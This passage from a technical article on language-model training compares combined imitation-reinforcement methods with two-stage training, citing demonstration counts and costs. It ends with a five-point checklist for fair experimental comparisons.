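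They had no two-stage run with 450 or 4,500 demonstrations. Their imitation baseline, trained on the full set, also looks weak, since it scored 31.9 while Lv and colleagues got 36.9 by imitation with the same model. The results show that a few hundred demonstrations can help reinforcement training, but not that a combined method uses them better than two-stage training would.

Ding and colleagues ran two-stage training with only 1,000 demonstrations. The small set helped Llama 3.2 3B, which could barely solve the problems beforehand. The model reached 25.0, compared with 12.2 for HPT and 8.5 for LUFFY, even though these combined methods had about 37,000 demonstrations. The set did not help Qwen2.5 7B, which could already solve the problems. That model's best ceiling after imitation was about 77, no higher than with reinforcement alone. The demonstrations were carefully chosen and averaged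 almost 10,000 tokens, so they contained more material than 1,000 ordinary answers.

ReLIFT may be the most promising way to save money on demonstrations, because a team can see which problems the model fails before paying for solutions. When Limozin and colleagues repeated it, ReLIFT took 138 imitation steps with 64 examples each, so it needed at most 8,832 demonstrations. At the expert price of $10 per demonstration used earlier, those would cost about $88,000, compared with $460,000 for solutions to all 46,000 problems. Limozin and colleagues gave two-stage training the full set, but a fair test for a team on a budget would give it the same 8,832 demonstrations.

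### Checklist for a fair comparison

A team that wants to compare a combined method with two stages on its own task should check five things:

1. **Equal data.** Give each method the same prompts and demonstrations, and enough steps to use them. Record how many demonstrations each run actually processes, since a run that stops early may see only a small part of the set.
2. **Equal compute.** Count the cost of writing answers as well as training on them. An answer that the model writes and then learns from takes about a third more computation than a demonstration of the same length.
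3. **Tuned baselines.** Search for good settings for every method, including the learning rate for imitation. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does this for LUFFY, trying three values of its main setting before using it as a baseline. If imitation leaves a model far worse than it started, find out why before running the second stage.
4. **Several seeds.** Repeat the whole process at least three times, including both stages of the two-stage run. Three reinforcement runs from one imitation-trained model don't show how much the imitation stage varies.
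5. **A second training framework.** Repeat the imitation stage in different software and compare the loss, the size of the gradients and the final scores. As a quicker test, update the model once on a batch of short and long answers, first processing the batch whole and then in pieces. Apart from rounding, the resulting weights should be the same, and either of the bugs described above would make them differ.
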